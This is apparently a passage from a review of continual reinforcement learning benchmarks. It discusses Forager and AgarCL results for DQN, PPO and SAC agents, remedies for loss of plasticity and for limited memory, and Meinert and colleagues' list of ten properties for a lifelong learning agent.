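An agent that has learned to eat purple mushrooms at the top must move to the other half and eat the other colour, then switch back in the next phase. Tang and colleagues ran agents for 10 million steps, or 40 phases, and chose the agents' settings using only the first tenth of the run. DQN got slightly worse over time and PPO got much worse. Both did even worse when the researchers stopped the learning halfway through, which shows that the agents had been readjusting after each switch, though not very well.

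They then tried remedies for loss of plasticity and ways to give the agent some memory. The simplest memory was a *trace*, a running average of recent rewards that the agent receives as an extra input. With the setting they chose for DQN, each reward counts 10% less with every step, so its influence halves in about seven steps. Even a memory this short can help after a switch. A few bad mushrooms lower the trace, and the network can respond to the low value without changing its weights.

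| Addition | Effect on DQN | Effect on PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pull weights towards their starting values | Significant gain | Prevented the decline |
| Pull weights towards zero | No significant gain | Largely prevented the decline |
| Shrink weights and add noise at intervals | No significant gain | Largely prevented the decline |
| CReLU | Significant gain | Not tested |
| Reset inactive units (ReDo) | Significant gain | Not tested |
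| Permanent and transient estimates (PT-DQN) | No significant gain | Not tested |
| Trace of recent rewards | About as good as ReDo | Large gain, with a slower decline |
| Recurrent network | Gain, but less than the trace | Best result, with no decline |

The most useful addition to PPO was a recurrent network, which was not meant to preserve the agent's ability to learn. With it, PPO performed almost as well as the search program, which knew the position and current value of every mushroom. None of the remedies for plasticity loss brought an agent close to that level. The recurrent network gave PPO a better idea of where it was and what was going on, and the loss of plasticity disappeared as well.

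The recurrent PPO agent also did significantly worse when its learning stopped, so it had been relying on both memory and continued learning. But without learning, it and the agents with a trace still did better than the other agents. This fits the point about the choice of basis, since an agent that can remember more has to relearn less.

A third version of Forager generates new tasks indefinitely. Four regions each have their own species of mushroom, with a random colour and a value that rises and falls over time. Every 100 steps, a cue lasting 10 steps shows which region is best. Once the agent has eaten 10,000 mushrooms of one species, a new species with a different colour and pattern of value replaces it. The agent's behaviour therefore affects what changes and when, unlike in a scheduled sequence of Atari games.

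All the versions of PPO stopped improving early in the 10 million steps. Combining a recurrent network with a trace helped slightly. A search program did much better even though it saw no further than the agents, but it knew the current value of each mushroom and they did not.

This version may not require endless learning. The colours and values are new each time, but the method for generating them stays the same. An agent with enough memory might learn a general routine, such as following the cue and sampling any new colour, and then need no further changes to its weights. The limited agents that Tang and colleagues tested probably do need to keep learning. Forager is also deliberately simple. It has no physics, the agent has only four moves, and the experiments don't test whether agents can build complex skills from simpler ones.

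### AgarCL

*The Cell Must Go On* (Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues, 2025) presents a richer world called AgarCL. It copies Agar.io, an online game in which players control round cells in a dish. A cell grows by absorbing food pellets and smaller cells, and must avoid larger ones. Viruses can break up a large cell or shelter a small one. The game's makers did not design it for AI research, so keeping its rules should limit experimenter bias. However, the researchers wrote the opponents, which are simple programs.

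The reward is the change in the agent's mass, and the agent's circumstances change as it grows. It sees more of the dish, but loses mass faster and moves more slowly. Its speed is

$$v = \frac{100}{\text{mass}^{0.439}}.$$

At the starting mass of 25, the agent's speed is about 24 and it loses 0.2% of its mass, or 0.05 units, each second. One pellet replaces 20 seconds of losses. At a mass of 1,000, its speed is about 5 and it needs two pellets a second to stay the same size. Tactics that work for a small cell therefore gradually stop working as the agent succeeds and grows.

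If a larger cell absorbs the agent, the agent restarts with a mass of 25, but nothing else resets. The cell that ate it keeps the extra mass and may still be nearby.

Mohamed and colleagues ran DQN, PPO and SAC in the full game for 160 million frames, and none learned to play effectively. A single SAC run took more than seven days, so they couldn't easily try many variations. They also took the settings from a shorter version of the game instead of tuning them over the whole lifetime. This suits continual learning better, but other settings might have worked better.

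To test whether the game rewards continued learning, the researchers needed an agent that could play it. PPO learned a reasonable policy when they doubled the supply of pellets and made food and viruses reappear five times as often. When they stopped its learning after 32 or 48 million steps, the fixed policies did well at first but later collapsed. With four opponents instead of eight, PPO learned to collect pellets and avoid danger, and its fixed policy didn't collapse.

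PPO's policies didn't last in the harder version, but a sufficiently skilled fixed policy might, because the game's rules and the opponents' strategies never change. PPO with learning switched on also began to decline before 100 million frames. Three remedies for loss of plasticity seemed to prevent this decline, though results varied widely between runs, and none produced strong play. In a version with the normal supply of food, there was little sign of learning. Mohamed and colleagues conclude that the main obstacles are probably something other than loss of plasticity, perhaps exploration and credit assignment.

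They built a set of mini-games to separate the difficulties. The first six have no opponents or viruses, and at first they ran as ordinary episodes:

| Mini-game | Pellets | Starting mass | Mass loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Along a square path | 25 | No | All three methods about as good as a person |
| 2 | Along a square path | 25 | Yes | About half the human score |
| 3 | Along a square path | 1,000 | Yes | Worse again |
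| 4 | Scattered | 25 | No | Harder than with a path |
| 5 and 6 | Scattered | 25 and 1,000 | Yes | Only PPO learned anything useful |

Mini-games 1 and 2 differ only in the loss of mass, so the drop in performance between them has a clear cause, unlike a drop between two Atari games. Mohamed and colleagues then removed the resets and let the pellets grow back. No method succeeded in the games with a path. An agent that lost sight of the path had trouble finding it again, whereas in the earlier version the next reset would have put it back. Agents did better with scattered pellets, possibly because some food was usually in view.

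Further mini-games added one opponent or a virus. The agents couldn't reliably outgrow even an opponent that didn't chase them, and none learned to use a virus to split a larger cell and then absorb the pieces. A recurrent network didn't consistently improve performance, although it had been the most effective addition to PPO in Forager. Memory may matter less in AgarCL, or the agents may fail at something else before memory could help. The full game doesn't show which explanation is correct, and the mini-games do so only partly, because several are too hard for every agent tested.

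Forager is fast and simple enough for researchers to explain most of its results, but success there may not carry over to richer worlds. AgarCL combines many of the difficulties that a lifelong learner would face, but a very low score gives little information about which of them caused the agent to fail.

### Ten properties in one agent

Meinert and colleagues approach the problem from the other direction. They first list what they would want from an agent that learns throughout its life, then examine a selection of existing methods and benchmarks in that light. Their list has ten properties:

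1. *Learning without tasks or resets.* Nobody tells the agent which task it faces or when the task changes, nothing undoes its past actions, and it learns the whole time.
2. *Stability and plasticity.* It keeps useful skills and remains able to learn new ones.
3. *Limited capacity.* It works within fixed limits on storage, model size and computation, and chooses what to keep.
4. *Flexible computation.* It spends little effort on simple problems and more on complex ones.
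5. *Active sensing.* It controls what it observes and how closely.
6. *Long memory.* It recalls old information when it becomes relevant, and connects delayed results with the actions that caused them.
7. *Learning without reward.* It picks up knowledge and skills before any reward makes them useful.
8. *Prediction.* It maintains a model of the world that covers the effects of possible actions and how uncertain they are.
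9. *Trade-offs.* It weighs delays, risks and competing goals, and revises the balance when priorities change.
10. *Planning.* It builds plans out of reusable parts and can pursue several at once.

Unless the agent was learning under the conditions described by the first property, Meinert and colleagues don't accept evidence that the other properties work together. A standard Atari run can't provide that evidence, however high the score, because it resets after every game.

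Each benchmark they examine covers only some of the ten properties, and they know of no published evaluation in which a single agent showed all ten.

Meinert and colleagues call their list of ten properties opinionated. They say that an agent might learn continually without all ten, and that having them all wouldn't prove that it learns continually. Two earlier lists by other researchers had five and seven entries, partly because they grouped things differently, so the number ten has no special significance. A benchmark that left out planning, for instance, could still be a good test of lifelong learning.

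They also propose a small world, which people can play too. Its simple rules interact so that several of the abilities matter within one unbroken life. They suggest a separate measure for each ability, because a single score can have many explanations. These measures can't cover the whole list, because limited capacity, for example, concerns how much memory and computation the agent uses as well as how it behaves.

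Nobody has yet compared agents in this world. If current methods fail there as completely as they do in AgarCL, the separate measures may all be close to zero and reveal little. Even with better agents, one ability may affect the measure of another. For example, an agent that explores poorly will have few chances to show that it can remember.
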